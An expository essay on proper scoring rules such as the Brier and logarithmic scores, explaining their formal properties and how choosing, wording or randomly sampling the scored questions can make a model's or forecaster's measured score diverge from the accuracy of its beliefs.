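# Can proper scoring rules be gamed by selecting which questions a model is scored on?

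## What a scoring rule rewards, and which properties it can have

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability judgement once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the formula computes a score from the 70% and whether it rained. Meteorologists have graded forecasts this way since the 1950s. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes how scoring rules are also used in economics to elicit people's beliefs, and in public forecasting tournaments such as the Good Judgement Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic score. Statisticians also fit models to data by minimising the same formulas.

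The best-known of these rules are proper, which means that forecasters cannot expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they hold. This is true for each scored question, but it doesn't restrict which questions are scored, so proper rules can be gamed by selecting questions. The forecaster, an organiser or whoever builds a benchmark may make the selection, or it may depend on which events happen to occur. How much harm follows depends on who selects the questions and what they know at the time. Making this exact requires a few definitions.

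### The Brier rule, the logarithmic rule and honesty

A credence b is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The truth-value v is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier penalty is the squared distance (b − v)², averaged over the scored questions. The logarithmic penalty is −ln b for a truth and −ln(1 − b) for a falsehood. A credence of 0.8 in a truth therefore gets a penalty of 0.04 under the Brier rule and about 0.22 under the logarithmic rule; the same credence in a falsehood gets 0.64 and about 1.61. The rules differ most at the extremes, where certainty in a falsehood gets a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. Lower scores are better here, though some of the literature flips the sign.

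Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier's paper of 1950 with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Economists call a rule strictly proper when reporting one's actual credence, and nothing else, gives the lowest expected penalty. For the Brier rule the proof is short. Suppose the chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports c. With probability p it rains and she pays (1 − c)²; with probability 1 − p it stays dry and she pays c². Her expected penalty is

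p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The term (c − p)² is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when c = p. The formula gives the penalty the forecaster expects if p is her own credence, or her average penalty in the long run if p is the true chance.

Many natural-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty is the plain distance |b − v| and p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty she does not have. The philosopher James M. Joyce gives a worse case in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). Under plain distance, someone who gives each face of a fair die a credence of 1/6 receives an average penalty of 10/36, while someone who is certain that no face will come up receives only 6/36. This holds however the die lands, so contradictory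 credences always score better than the correct ones. The Brier rule ranks the two correctly, with a penalty of 5/36 for the first person and 6/36 for the second.

The remaining term, p(1 − p), matters most for the selection of questions. The forecaster incurs this expected penalty whatever they report, even if they know and report the true chance, and it is largest when that chance is one half.

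| True chance p | Brier, honest report | Brier, report off by 0.1 | Logarithmic, honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

A forecaster whose reports are off by 0.1 on questions with a true probability of 0.9 gets an average Brier score of 0.10, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows and reports the exact probability of a fair coin toss averages 0.25. These scores are consistent with the rule being proper, since each forecaster would have done worse on average if she had moved her report further from the true probability. However, the two scores can't be read as a comparison of skill.

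Under any strictly proper rule, not just the squared one, honest forecasts have a higher expected penalty on some questions than on others. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected penalty under any proper rule splits into an "entropy", the penalty for an honest report, and a "divergence", the extra penalty for a dishonest or mistaken one. For a strictly proper rule, the entropy is strictly concave. On a yes/no question, if a forecast that is certain and correct gets no penalty, the entropy rises from zero and falls back to zero as the probability of a yes goes from 0 to 1.

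Strictly proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven imagines three colleagues predicting an election with three candidates. All give the eventual winner 0.4, but two of them split the rest as 0.1 and 0.5, while the third splits it evenly. The Brier rule gives the even split a better score (0.18 against 0.21, where lower is better). The version of the logarithmic rule that depends only on the credence in the winner gives all three the same score.

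### Joyce's conditions

Joyce sets out several properties that a measure of epistemic quality might have. He writes S(b, v) for the penalty on a whole list of credences b = (b₁, …, b_N) when the truth-values are v = (v₁, …, v_N). For simplicity, he assumes that exactly one proposition in the list is true. The examples here mostly use separate yes/no questions, for which the properties are stated the same way.

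Truth-directedness is the least controversial property. If |bₙ − vₙ| ≤ |b*ₙ − vₙ| for every n, with a strict inequality for at least one, then S(b, v) < S(b*, v). If it rains on Monday and stays dry on Tuesday, moving one's credences in rain from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.3) must improve the score. The condition doesn't cover mixed changes. Moving from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.4) brings Monday's credence closer to the truth and takes Tuesday's further away, and whether that improves the score depends on the rule.

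Separability says that one can compare two sets of credences while ignoring the propositions on which they agree. In symbols, let b and c differ only on a sublist Y, and let b* and c* repeat those same credences on Y while sharing some other credences outside it. Then S(b, v) ≥ S(c, v) exactly when S(b*, v) ≥ S(c*, v). If the mixed change in the rain forecasts is an improvement when the credence for Wednesday is 0.1, it is also one when the credence for Wednesday is 0.9. Joyce calls this an atomistic picture and lets those who think of a belief system as a whole reject it. The usual way to satisfy it is an additive rule,

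S(b, v) = Σ λₙ · sₙ(bₙ, vₙ),

where sₙ is the penalty for a single credence and the weights λₙ are non-negative, sum to one, and do not depend on the credences or the truth-values.

Extensionality says that nothing matters except the credences and the truth-values. If two lists of propositions, however different in subject, have bₙ = b*ₙ and vₙ = v*ₙ all the way down, they get the same score. A credence of 0.8 in a truth about the number of blades of grass on a lawn costs exactly what a credence of 0.8 in a truth about the constants of physics costs. (Philosophers also use the word for a different condition, about relabelling possible worlds.)

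The last condition, 0/1-symmetry, requires that s(b, 1) = s(1 − b, 0) for a single proposition. A credence of 0.8 in a truth gets the same penalty as a credence of 0.2 in a falsehood, since both miss by 0.2. The Brier and logarithmic rules, applied proposition by proposition, satisfy all four conditions.

Extensionality is stronger than it looks, because in an additive rule it leaves no room for weights. Suppose the grass gets a weight of 1/4 and the physics 3/4, with Brier penalties for both. Both propositions are true. One person has 0.9 in the physics and 0.6 in the grass, and pays ¾ · 0.01 + ¼ · 0.16 = 0.0475. Another has the same two credences the other way round and pays ¾ · 0.16 + ¼ · 0.01 = 0.1225. List each person's better-placed proposition first and the two lists are identical: credences (0.9, 0.6), truth-values (1, 1). Extensionality demands equal scores, and only equal weights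 deliver them. The same reasoning rules out using one penalty function for physics and another for grass. What remains is

S(b, v) = (1/N) Σ s(bₙ, vₙ),

a plain average with a single yardstick. The weight of each proposition is now 1/N, so it depends on how many others are on the list with it.

### Negation symmetry is the weaker property

Now apply extensionality to a pair, a proposition X and its negation not-X, and compare the list (X, not-X) with the list (not-X, X). The same credences and truth-values must give the same score on both lists. Joyce also assumes that the order of a list makes no difference, and together these give

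S((b, c), (v, 1 − v)) = S((c, b), (1 − v, v)).

Someone with credence b in X and c in not-X when X is true gets the same score as someone with credence c in X and b in not-X when X is false. For example, credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain on a wet day score the same as 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in no rain on a dry day. This property is called negation symmetry, and it follows from extensionality.

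It is easy to mistake this for 0/1-symmetry, but negation symmetry constrains only the total for the pair. Joyce gives a strictly proper rule that shows the gap:

s(b, 1) = (1 − b)³ and s(b, 0) = ½(3b² − 2b³).

Under this rule, the penalty is 0.008 for a credence of 0.8 in a truth and 0.052 for a credence of 0.2 in a falsehood, more than six times as much, so 0/1-symmetry fails. The pair's total penalty is still 0.060 on both days. On the wet day it is 0.008 for rain plus 0.052 for no rain, and on the dry day it is 0.052 for rain plus 0.008 for no rain. The asymmetry cancels as long as both members of the pair are on the list, but if one were left out, the totals for the two days would differ.

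Joyce argues that a good rule should also satisfy 0/1-symmetry, using the example of two people in different possible worlds. Jack has credence 0.8 in X and 0.4 in not-X, and X is true. Mack has credence 0.2 in X and 0.6 in not-X, and X is false. (Neither is coherent, because their credences don't sum to 1 as the laws of probability require.) Each misses by 0.2 on X and by 0.4 on not-X, so it seems unfair to grade them differently. The Brier rule gives each a total of 0.20. The cubic rule gives Jack 0.184 and Mack 0.116, and extensionality allows this difference because the two lists of numbers are different.

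Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argues for the one-proposition version more directly. For a coherent person, believing something to degree p is the same as believing its negation to degree 1 − p, so the two should have the same inaccuracy. This is persuasive if they are a single belief with a single score. Someone who uses the cubic rule will answer that they are two beliefs, scored separately, and that only the sum of their scores needs to make sense. Both rules are proper, so propriety does not settle the matter.

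### Should important questions count for more?

Extensionality is the most sharply disputed of the four conditions. Its critics, as Joyce presents them, hold that confidence in a specific truth is a greater achievement than equal confidence in a vague one, and that being right about something important is worth more than being right about something trivial. Its defenders reply that this confuses accuracy with other things. A specific claim takes more evidence to justify, and an error about an important one may do more damage, but neither fact changes how close the credence is to the truth. Joyce finds extensionality plausible for pure accuracy but leaves the verdict to his readers, and he later allows that some kinds of evaluation will call for weights.

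A subtler complaint concerns falsehoods that are close to the truth. Copernicus was confident that the earth's orbit is circular, and Kepler that it is elliptical. Both were strictly wrong, so under extensionality the two beliefs get the same score. In an earlier paper (1998), Joyce answered that Kepler would also believe many more truths that follow from an ellipse, so his beliefs as a whole would score better without any special weighting. Oddie tests this on a toy case with four states of the weather, hot or cold and rainy or dry. These yield fifteen distinct answers, counting every "either this state or that one". Suppose it is in fact hot and rainy. Someone certain that it is hot and dry gets eight of the fifteen wrong, and so does someone certain that it is cold and dry, who has both features wrong. If all fifteen answers have equal weight, the person who is closer to the truth therefore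 scores no better.

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, concludes that some propositions should weigh more than others, and that the interests of the believer or the scorer determine which ones. In one of his examples, it will be both rainy and windy. A forecaster gives that outcome 0.1 and each of the other three combinations 0.3, then rules out "neither rain nor wind" and scales up the rest in proportion. Her credence in rain rises from 0.4 to 0.57, as does her credence in wind. If those are the propositions that count, her Brier penalty on each falls from 0.36 to 0.18. If the scorer instead cares whether rain and wind go together (both or neither), her credence that they do falls from 0.4 to 0.14, and her penalty rises from 0.36 to 0.73. The same revision can therefore improve or worsen her score depending on which propositions get more weight, even though the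 rule is strictly proper either way.

Weights preserve the incentive to report honestly as long as they are fixed in advance. Each term of the sum has its lowest expected value when the report on that proposition is honest, and multiplying the term by a positive constant does not change which report minimizes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes Ben Levinstein's example of weights that vary with the outcome: a person's well-being matters a great deal to you in the worlds where you meet and fall in love, and hardly at all in the worlds where you never do. Although the difference in importance is real, Levinstein shows that a rule with such weights is no longer strictly proper.

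In Douven's example, a teacher has credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 that a student will get an A, a B or a C. The scoring rule penalises credence in a wrong grade more heavily the further that grade is from the right one. Judged by these credences, the teacher's expected penalty is 0.123, but he could lower it to 0.118 by switching to 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306, with no new evidence about the student. Judged by his new credences, another switch would lower the expected penalty again, and after 442 rounds his credence is about 0.83 in a B and 0.08 in each of the other grades.

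Critics of extensionality can weight questions by importance and still keep the scoring rule proper, provided they assign the weights before anyone knows the answers. But two people scored under different weights no longer have scores on a common scale. Giving a question a weight of zero amounts to leaving it out.

### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency, so about 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% are true. Calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of questions at each probability. Calibration differs from accuracy, and it fails truth-directedness. Suppose one proposition is true and another is false. Credences of 0.5 in each are perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of the claims at 0.5 are true. Credences of 0.9 in the truth and 0.1 in the falsehood are both closer to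 the truth, yet they have a calibration error of 0.1, because all of the claims at 0.9 are true and none of those at 0.1 are. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the pairs correctly, at 0.25 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Joyce explains the relation with a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy: the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term, which squares the gaps, and a term for how well the credences sort truths from falsehoods. The first pair's score comes entirely from the sorting term and the second's entirely from the calibration term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports a tighter link from work by Williams and Pettigrew. If someone must give every proposition on a list the same credence, the natural best choice is the share of them that are true. Among continuous additive measures,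 the strictly proper ones are exactly those that agree with this on every list. Calibration is thus one component of accuracy, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing, which makes it possible to manufacture calibration in various ways.

### Beliefs and reports

Economists and philosophers use the same scoring formulas for different purposes. Economists use them to design incentives. For example, an employer who docks a weather forecaster's pay by the amount of the penalty wants the forecaster to do best by saying what she thinks. Joyce, a philosopher, uses them to evaluate the beliefs themselves. On his view, people do not choose their credences to lower a penalty, and it is doubtful that they choose them at all. A bad score is a criticism of the belief and does not imply that the person should have done something else.

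Joyce argues that a measure of belief should be proper even when no one needs an incentive to report honestly, because an improper measure makes some reasonable beliefs undermine themselves. Suppose all you know about a coin is that its chance of heads is 0.7. Your credence should be 0.7, but under the plain-distance rule you would estimate that a credence of 1 is better, so your own beliefs would give you a reason to distrust them. To generalise this argument, Joyce needs it to be true that some evidence could justify any coherent set of credences. He argues for this by supposing that the credences match known chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan Hájek's objection that some propositions, such as those about chances themselves, may not have chances, and adds that the worry might extend to ethics and mathematics. Douven thinks that how much impropriety matters depends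 on what the scoring is for. Joyce's argument seems sound at least for weather and coins.

What counts as gaming a rule also depends on whether the person being scored has pay at stake. A paid forecaster can volunteer for some questions and avoid others, and the complaint is that she earns by selection what she ought to earn by knowledge. A believer with no stake doesn't select questions on purpose, so the complaint must be that the measure gives a better score to new credences than to old ones when, on reflection, the change was for the worse.

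## A model scored on a fixed list of questions, or on a random sample

An organiser writes a list of questions in advance, a model answers them, and the organiser averages the penalties. The model also has credences in many propositions that are not on the list, and these don't affect the average. Its score can therefore improve while those credences get worse, even if nobody cheats.

### Two scored propositions out of four

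Take four propositions, A, B, C and D, with no logical connections between them, and suppose that all four are true. The organiser scores only A and B, and the model's credences change like this:

| | A | B | C | D | Brier score on A and B | Brier score on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.085 |
| After | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.425 |

Under the Brier rule, the measured penalty falls to a quarter of its original value, while the penalty over all four propositions becomes five times as large. The same problem occurs under the logarithmic rule, where the measured penalty falls from 0.51 to 0.22 while the penalty over all four rises from 0.31 to 1.26.

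Whether the organiser's score is a good scoring rule depends on which propositions we consider. For credences in A and B, the questions she asks, it is the Brier score, so she can truthfully advertise it as strictly proper. It is also truth-directed and extensional, and it would be negation-symmetric if A and not-A were both on the list.

As a score for all four credences, it is a weighted Brier score with weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0. Suppose the model's actual credences in A and B are p and q, and it reports a, b, c and d for the four propositions. Its expected penalty is

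½[p(1 − p) + (a − p)²] + ½[q(1 − q) + (b − q)²].

The reports c and d do not appear in the score, so honest reports on A and B reach the minimum whatever c and d are. The score is therefore proper over all four propositions, but not strictly proper.

This fault is milder than the table might suggest, because all of the model's improvement came from A and B, and it gained nothing by moving C and D from 0.9 to 0.1. But it lost nothing on the measured score either, so even a slight incentive from elsewhere is enough to make its credences in C and D inaccurate. For example, keeping them up to date might take work, or the model's developer might prefer it to be wrong about C.

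Truth-directedness also fails. It doesn't cover mixed changes like the one in the table, but it does cover moving C and D back up from 0.1 to 0.9 while A and B stay at 0.8. This moves two credences closer to the truth and none further from it, so the score should improve, but it stays at 0.04. Moving closer to the truth still never makes the score worse, but that is a weaker property.

We can test extensionality with a second model that has the same four credences in different places, 0.1 in A and B and 0.8 in C and D. If we list the first model's propositions in the order A, B, C, D and the second model's in the order C, D, A, B, both lists have credences (0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and every proposition is true. Extensionality therefore requires equal scores, and the full Brier score gives each model 0.425. The organiser, who scores only A and B, gives the first model 0.04 and the second 0.81.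 She may believe that all truths matter equally, but her scoring gives C and D zero weight.

The score is still additive, which explains why strict propriety and truth-directedness fail together. *Strict Propriety is Weak* (Campbell-Moore and Levinstein 2021) shows that an additive rule which is proper and strictly truth-directed must also be strictly proper. To see why for a single proposition, suppose someone with credence p expects a higher report, q, to do exactly as well as p, and let r be a number between the two. Raising the report from r to q lowers the penalty by f if the proposition is true and raises it by g if it is false, and truth-directedness makes f and g positive. Since q is a best report for credence p, pf ≥ (1 − p)g. Since the rule is proper, a person with credence r can't expect to gain by reporting q, so rf ≤ (1 − r)g. But r is larger than p, so rf > pf ≥ (1 − p)g > (1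 − r)g, which is a contradiction. (The case of q below p is the same in reverse.) For C and D, f and g are both zero, so there is no contradiction.

A scoring rule that isn't additive can be proper without being strictly proper, even if any move towards the truth improves the score. Pruss (2022), in *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety*, gives an example that replaces a person's credences in two exclusive outcomes with the nearest pair that sums to 1, then applies the Brier rule to that pair. Credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.5 in tails are scored as 0.6 and 0.4, so a person whose credences are 0.6 and 0.4 expects to do equally well by reporting 0.7 and 0.5. An ordinary average over questions is additive, so this problem arises only if the organiser adjusts the answers before scoring them.

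### Asking about not-X in place of X

A list also fixes how each question is worded. The organiser can ask about X or about not-X, and a coherent model that assigns 0.8 to one assigns 0.2 to the other. Under a rule that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, such as the Brier score, that model gets the same score with either wording.

Strict propriety alone does not guarantee this, as the cubic rule showed. Joyce obtains that rule from a recipe in which one picks almost any penalty for truths that falls as the credence rises, and an integral supplies the matching penalty for falsehoods. Starting from plain distance for truths, the same recipe gives

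s(b, 1) = 1 − b and s(b, 0) = −b − ln(1 − b).

Joyce prints the second formula with an added constant of 1. The constant does not affect propriety, because no report can change it. Without it, a credence of 0 in a falsehood receives a penalty of 0, as it should.

Under this rule a credence of 0.8 in a true X costs 0.2. The same opinion, asked as not-X, is a credence of 0.2 in a falsehood and costs about 0.023, almost nine times less. The gap depends on how confident the model is, and for a model that is badly wrong it reverses:

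| Credence in X (which is true) | Penalty if asked about X | Penalty if asked about not-X | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.023 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 1.403 | 2.303 |

A question writer who doesn't know the answers can exploit this too. If a model gives X a probability of 0.8 and that matches the true chance, its average penalty is 0.32 when the question is about X and 0.18 when it is about not-X. The writer can therefore improve the model's expected score by wording each question so that the model's answer falls below one half. This doesn't change the model's credences, and the model still does best by answering each question honestly.

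The organiser could use a symmetric rule instead. If she prefers to keep this one, she can ask about both X and not-X and add the penalties, as in the last column. For any coherent model, the sum is −ln b, the ordinary logarithmic penalty, which is symmetric. If she tosses a coin to decide which of the two to ask about, the average penalty is half that.

Neither a fixed list nor a random sample protects against incoherence. In Joyce's example, Jack has a credence of 0.8 in X, which is true, and 0.4 in not-X. His Brier penalty is 0.04 if the organiser asks about X and 0.16 if she asks about not-X.

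### What coherence settles about the questions left out

The model could assign any credences to C and D because they had no logical connection to A and B. Credences of (0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1), for example, are coherent. The model has less freedom with unscored propositions that are built from scored ones.

Suppose the organiser scores A and B, and the model also has a credence in "A and B". Write a, b and c for its credences in A, in B and in the conjunction. If the model is coherent, these three numbers determine its credence in each possible combination:

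- both true: c
- only A true: a − c
- only B true: b − c
- neither true: 1 − a − b + c

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with the general result that a list of credences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible lists of truth-values. The four quantities above are the weights. None can be negative, so c is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least the larger of zero and a + b − 1.

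A coherent model with credence 0.6 in each of A and B can have any credence from 0.2 to 0.6 in their conjunction. With 0.8 in each, the range is 0.6 to 0.8. The improvement in the four-proposition example was therefore large enough that the model's credence in the conjunction could not fall. After a smaller improvement, it can. Suppose a coherent model moves from 0.6 in each of A, B and "A and B" to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. If A and B are both true, its Brier score on those two improves from 0.16 to 0.09, but its score on all three worsens from 0.16 to 0.18.

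Scoring all three closes this gap, because the three credences fix a coherent model's credences in the four combinations, and therefore every other credence it can have about A and B. With 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the model must have 0.9 in "A or B" and 0.2 in "exactly one of A and B". More generally, the scored credences, whatever their values, fix a coherent model's credence in a further proposition if that proposition's truth-value equals a weighted sum of the scored propositions' truth-values, with fixed weights and perhaps an added constant. "A or B" meets this condition because its truth-value is that of A plus that of B minus that of "A and B". When only A and B are scored, "A and B" does not meet it, so the model's credence in it is fixed only in special cases, such as when the model is certain of both.

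A credence settled in this way need not be a good one. Suppose a model starts with credence 0.5 in each of A, B and their conjunction, so it is certain that A and B are either both true or both false. Both are true, and the model moves to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Its average Brier score on the three improves from 0.25 to 0.02, but its credence that A and B have the same truth-value drops from 1, the correct value, to 0.8. The organiser could at least calculate this drop from the scored answers.

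Scoring enough propositions to determine all of a model's credences is rarely practical. Two logically unrelated propositions have four possible combinations of truth values, and covering them requires scoring three credences. For n such propositions there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2ⁿ − 1 credences to score, which is 15 for four propositions and 1,023 for ten.

All these limits assume a coherent model. An incoherent model can report 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 on the scored propositions and still have a credence of 0.05 in "A or B", far below its credence in A alone. The scored answers would not reveal this incoherence.

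### The theorem of Predd and colleagues

A well-known theorem might seem to show that a proper scoring rule already deals with incoherent models. One forecast strongly dominates another if its total penalty is lower whatever happens, and weakly dominates it if its total penalty is never higher. For a total that sums penalties under a continuous, strictly proper rule, Predd and colleagues prove that every incoherent forecast is strongly dominated by some coherent forecast, and that no other forecast even weakly dominates a coherent one. De Finetti had shown this for squared penalties, and in 1982 Dennis Lindley obtained a related result for a wide class of rules, though he had to transform the credences first. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss 2021) extends the dominance result to strictly proper rules that are not additive, given a continuity condition.

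For the Brier rule, the proof is geometric. Each forecast is represented by a point with one coordinate per proposition, and its total penalty is the squared distance from that point to the point representing the actual truth-values. The coherent forecasts form a solid body with flat sides, whose corners are the possible lists of truth-values. If a forecast lies outside the body, the nearest point of the body is closer to every corner than the forecast is, so it has a lower penalty whatever the actual truth-values are. For other strictly proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a different measure of separation, called a Bregman divergence. The rest of the argument still holds, with some extra work for rules that can give infinite penalties.

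As an example, take a model with 0.8 in A, 0.8 in B and only 0.2 in "A and B", where coherence requires at least 0.6. The nearest coherent forecast is 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Here are the total Brier penalties over the three propositions:

| What turns out to be true | Incoherent forecast | Nearest coherent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Only one of them | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 1.32 | 1.00 |

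The coherent forecast is better in every row. But suppose the organiser scores only A and B, and both are true. The incoherent model's average penalty is then 0.04, and adopting the coherent forecast would raise it to 0.11. So a correction that is certain to improve the model's credences taken together can worsen its measured score.

This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the propositions that enter the total. On the list (A, B), credences of 0.8 and 0.8 are coherent, so no other credences dominate them. If the conjunction is on the list but carries no penalty, the rule for it is no longer strictly proper, and only weak dominance remains. Predd and colleagues note that dropping the requirement of a unique best report has this effect in general, and give the extreme example of a rule that assigns zero to everything. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*,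 uses the same rule to show that propriety alone gives no reason to prefer coherent credences. In the example, the model could become coherent by raising its credence in the conjunction to 0.7, without changing its measured score.

So the theorem gives an organiser a reason to put logically related questions on her list, because if the scored answers are incoherent, some alternative set of answers would score better in every possible case. It helps much less with selection. The credences (0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in four unrelated truths are coherent, so no alternative beats them in every case, but they still score very badly. A coherent forecast can also score worse than an incoherent one. If X is true, incoherent credences of 0.9 in X and 0.2 in not-X get a Brier score of 0.025, while coherent credences of 0.1 and 0.9 get 0.81.

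Philosophers also dispute whether the theorem shows that incoherence is irrational. Joyce reports Aaron Bronfman's objection that the coherent forecast that dominates under one rule may not dominate under another, so a person who doesn't know which rule is right has no safe alternative. Joyce replies that this matters only if no single rule is correct for the purpose at hand. Pruss objects that someone who thinks certain incoherent credences are reasonable will want those credences, too, to have the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from them, and no rule can both meet that demand and satisfy the theorem. Neither objection helps a model on a benchmark, where the organiser has chosen and announced the rule.

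### Drawing the questions at random

The organiser can do better by not fixing the list. Suppose that every proposition has some positive chance of being scored, and that this chance depends neither on the model's report nor on whether the proposition is true. Write πₙ for the chance that proposition n enters the score. The expected total penalty is then

Σ πₙ · E[s(bₙ, vₙ)],

where E stands for the expected value by the model's own lights. The chances act as weights fixed in advance, which preserve the incentive to report honestly. If the rule s is strictly proper, the random score is therefore strictly proper over all the propositions, including the ones that the organiser ends up not scoring. With πₙ = 0 for C and D, the formula gives back the fixed list and its fault.

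If all the chances are equal, the expected average over the sample is the average over the whole set, so the organiser also has an unbiased measurement. With unequal chances the total leans towards the likelier questions, and she can correct this by dividing each penalty by its chance of being drawn. (The correction takes more care when the chance depends on the report.)

Applied to the four propositions, with two drawn at random, there are six equally likely pairs:

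| Pair drawn | Number of pairs | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| One of A and B, one of C and D | 4 | 0.085 | 0.425 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The average over the six draws is 0.085 before and 0.425 after, matching the true scores. A single draw can still mislead, because one time in six the organiser draws A and B and sees an improvement, as she did with the fixed list.

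The model, or whoever prepares it, must not be able to predict the draw. If the organiser draws 50 questions and announces them a week early, they are effectively a fixed list. It is safest to collect answers to every question and then draw the sample.

Experimental economists reached a similar arrangement for paying people who make many choices in one session. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) proves that paying for one randomly chosen problem is essentially the only method that gives subjects a reason to answer every problem truthfully, assuming only that people prefer a package of payments that is better whichever problem is chosen. Paying for every problem needs a different assumption, which rules out certain interactions between the payments. But people do not always behave as the proof requires. In an experiment by Brown and Healy (*Separated Decisions*),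 random selection failed to give the right incentives when subjects saw all their decisions together in one list, but it worked when the rows appeared in random order on separate screens.

A positive chance of being scored is also not enough if good answers take effort. Suppose that studying a question lowers the expected Brier penalty by 0.10, and that the effort is as bad for the forecaster as a penalty of 0.01. If the chance of being scored is 5%, studying saves only 0.005 on average, so a forecaster who cares only about the score and the effort will skip the work and honestly report an uninformed credence. Studying is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. The same problem arises in peer grading, where students mark each other's essays and a teaching assistant can check only a few. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*,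 study a scheme that compares a student's mark with a trusted one with some fixed probability and gives a constant reward otherwise. If the checks are frequent enough, doing the work and reporting it truthfully is the student's best strategy whatever the other students do. The main rival approach rewards students for agreeing with one another, which lets them coordinate on something easy to see, such as an essay's length or its grammar. Gao and colleagues identify a condition under which adding such rewards to the spot checks increases the number of checks needed, and they find that it holds for all the applicable schemes they know of.

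Choosing what to check without regard to the report is sufficient for honesty but not necessary. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider a home exam in which students report their own scores, between 0 and 1, and the teacher can retest a few of them. In one version of their scheme, anyone who reports 0.5 or less gets 0.5 with no retest. Above that, the chance of a retest rises with the report, and a student whose retest contradicts the report gets zero. A student who falsely reports 0.9 is retested with probability 4/9, so their expected score is 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5, and any other false report above 0.5 has the same expected score. Honest students get at least 0.5, so lying never raises a student's expected score. This works because the teacher matches the retest probability to what a liar would gain, and because a retest is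 assumed to reveal the true score. The drawback is that the weaker students are never checked, so the teacher can't tell a competence of 0.1 from one of 0.5.

Incentives are one use of random sampling, and detection is another. Suppose that a developer has damaged a model's credences on some of 1,000 questions, deliberately or not, and that an auditor draws 50 of the 1,000 after all the answers are in. If the model is bad on 100 questions, the chance that the sample misses every one of them is

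(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (851/951) ≈ 0.0045,

or about 0.45%. On average the sample contains five of the damaged answers. If the model is bad on only 5 questions, the sample misses all of them about 77% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the auditor would have to score about 450 of the 1,000.

This hardly affects the average score. Lowering the model's credence in 5 true propositions from 0.9 to 0.1 adds only 0.004 to its Brier score over 1,000 questions, whereas doing so for 100 adds 0.08. But it matters a great deal if those five questions are the ones someone will rely on. An auditor can give important questions a better chance of being drawn, but only if she knows in advance which ones they are. If each of the five has an independent 50% chance, she misses them all only about 3% of the time, and the score remains strictly proper. She can draw only from questions whose answers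 somebody can eventually establish, however. A proposition that can't be checked has no chance of being drawn, so the score doesn't constrain the model's credence in it, just as it didn't constrain the credences in C and D.

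## A poorly calibrated forecaster who adds easy questions

If questions are drawn at random, nobody can choose them. But suppose the forecaster can add her own. She gives 90% to each of ten claims, and only six are true. Her calibration error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, and her Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. She then adds thirty claims she knows to be true, perhaps sums she has just worked out. She can report them honestly at 100% or pretend to be only 90% sure.

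| | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original claims | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Plus thirty known truths, reported at 100% | 0.075 | 0.0825 |
| Plus thirty known truths, reported at 90% | 0 | 0.09 |

If she is honest, the ten original claims are still off by 0.30, but they now make up only a quarter of the list, so her calibration error falls to 0.075. If she lies, she puts all forty claims at 90%, and thirty-six of them are true, so her calibration error falls to zero. Under the Brier score, lying adds a penalty of 0.01 on each of the thirty easy claims, while honesty adds none. But both scores improve whether or not she lies, even though she hasn't changed her credence in any of the ten original claims.

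Propriety concerns only the choice between the last two rows. If a rule gives no penalty for a correct answer given with certainty, adding such answers lowers the average penalty. If the organiser added up the penalties instead of averaging them, the honest total would be 3.30 with or without the extra claims, but a forecaster could then lower her total by answering fewer questions.

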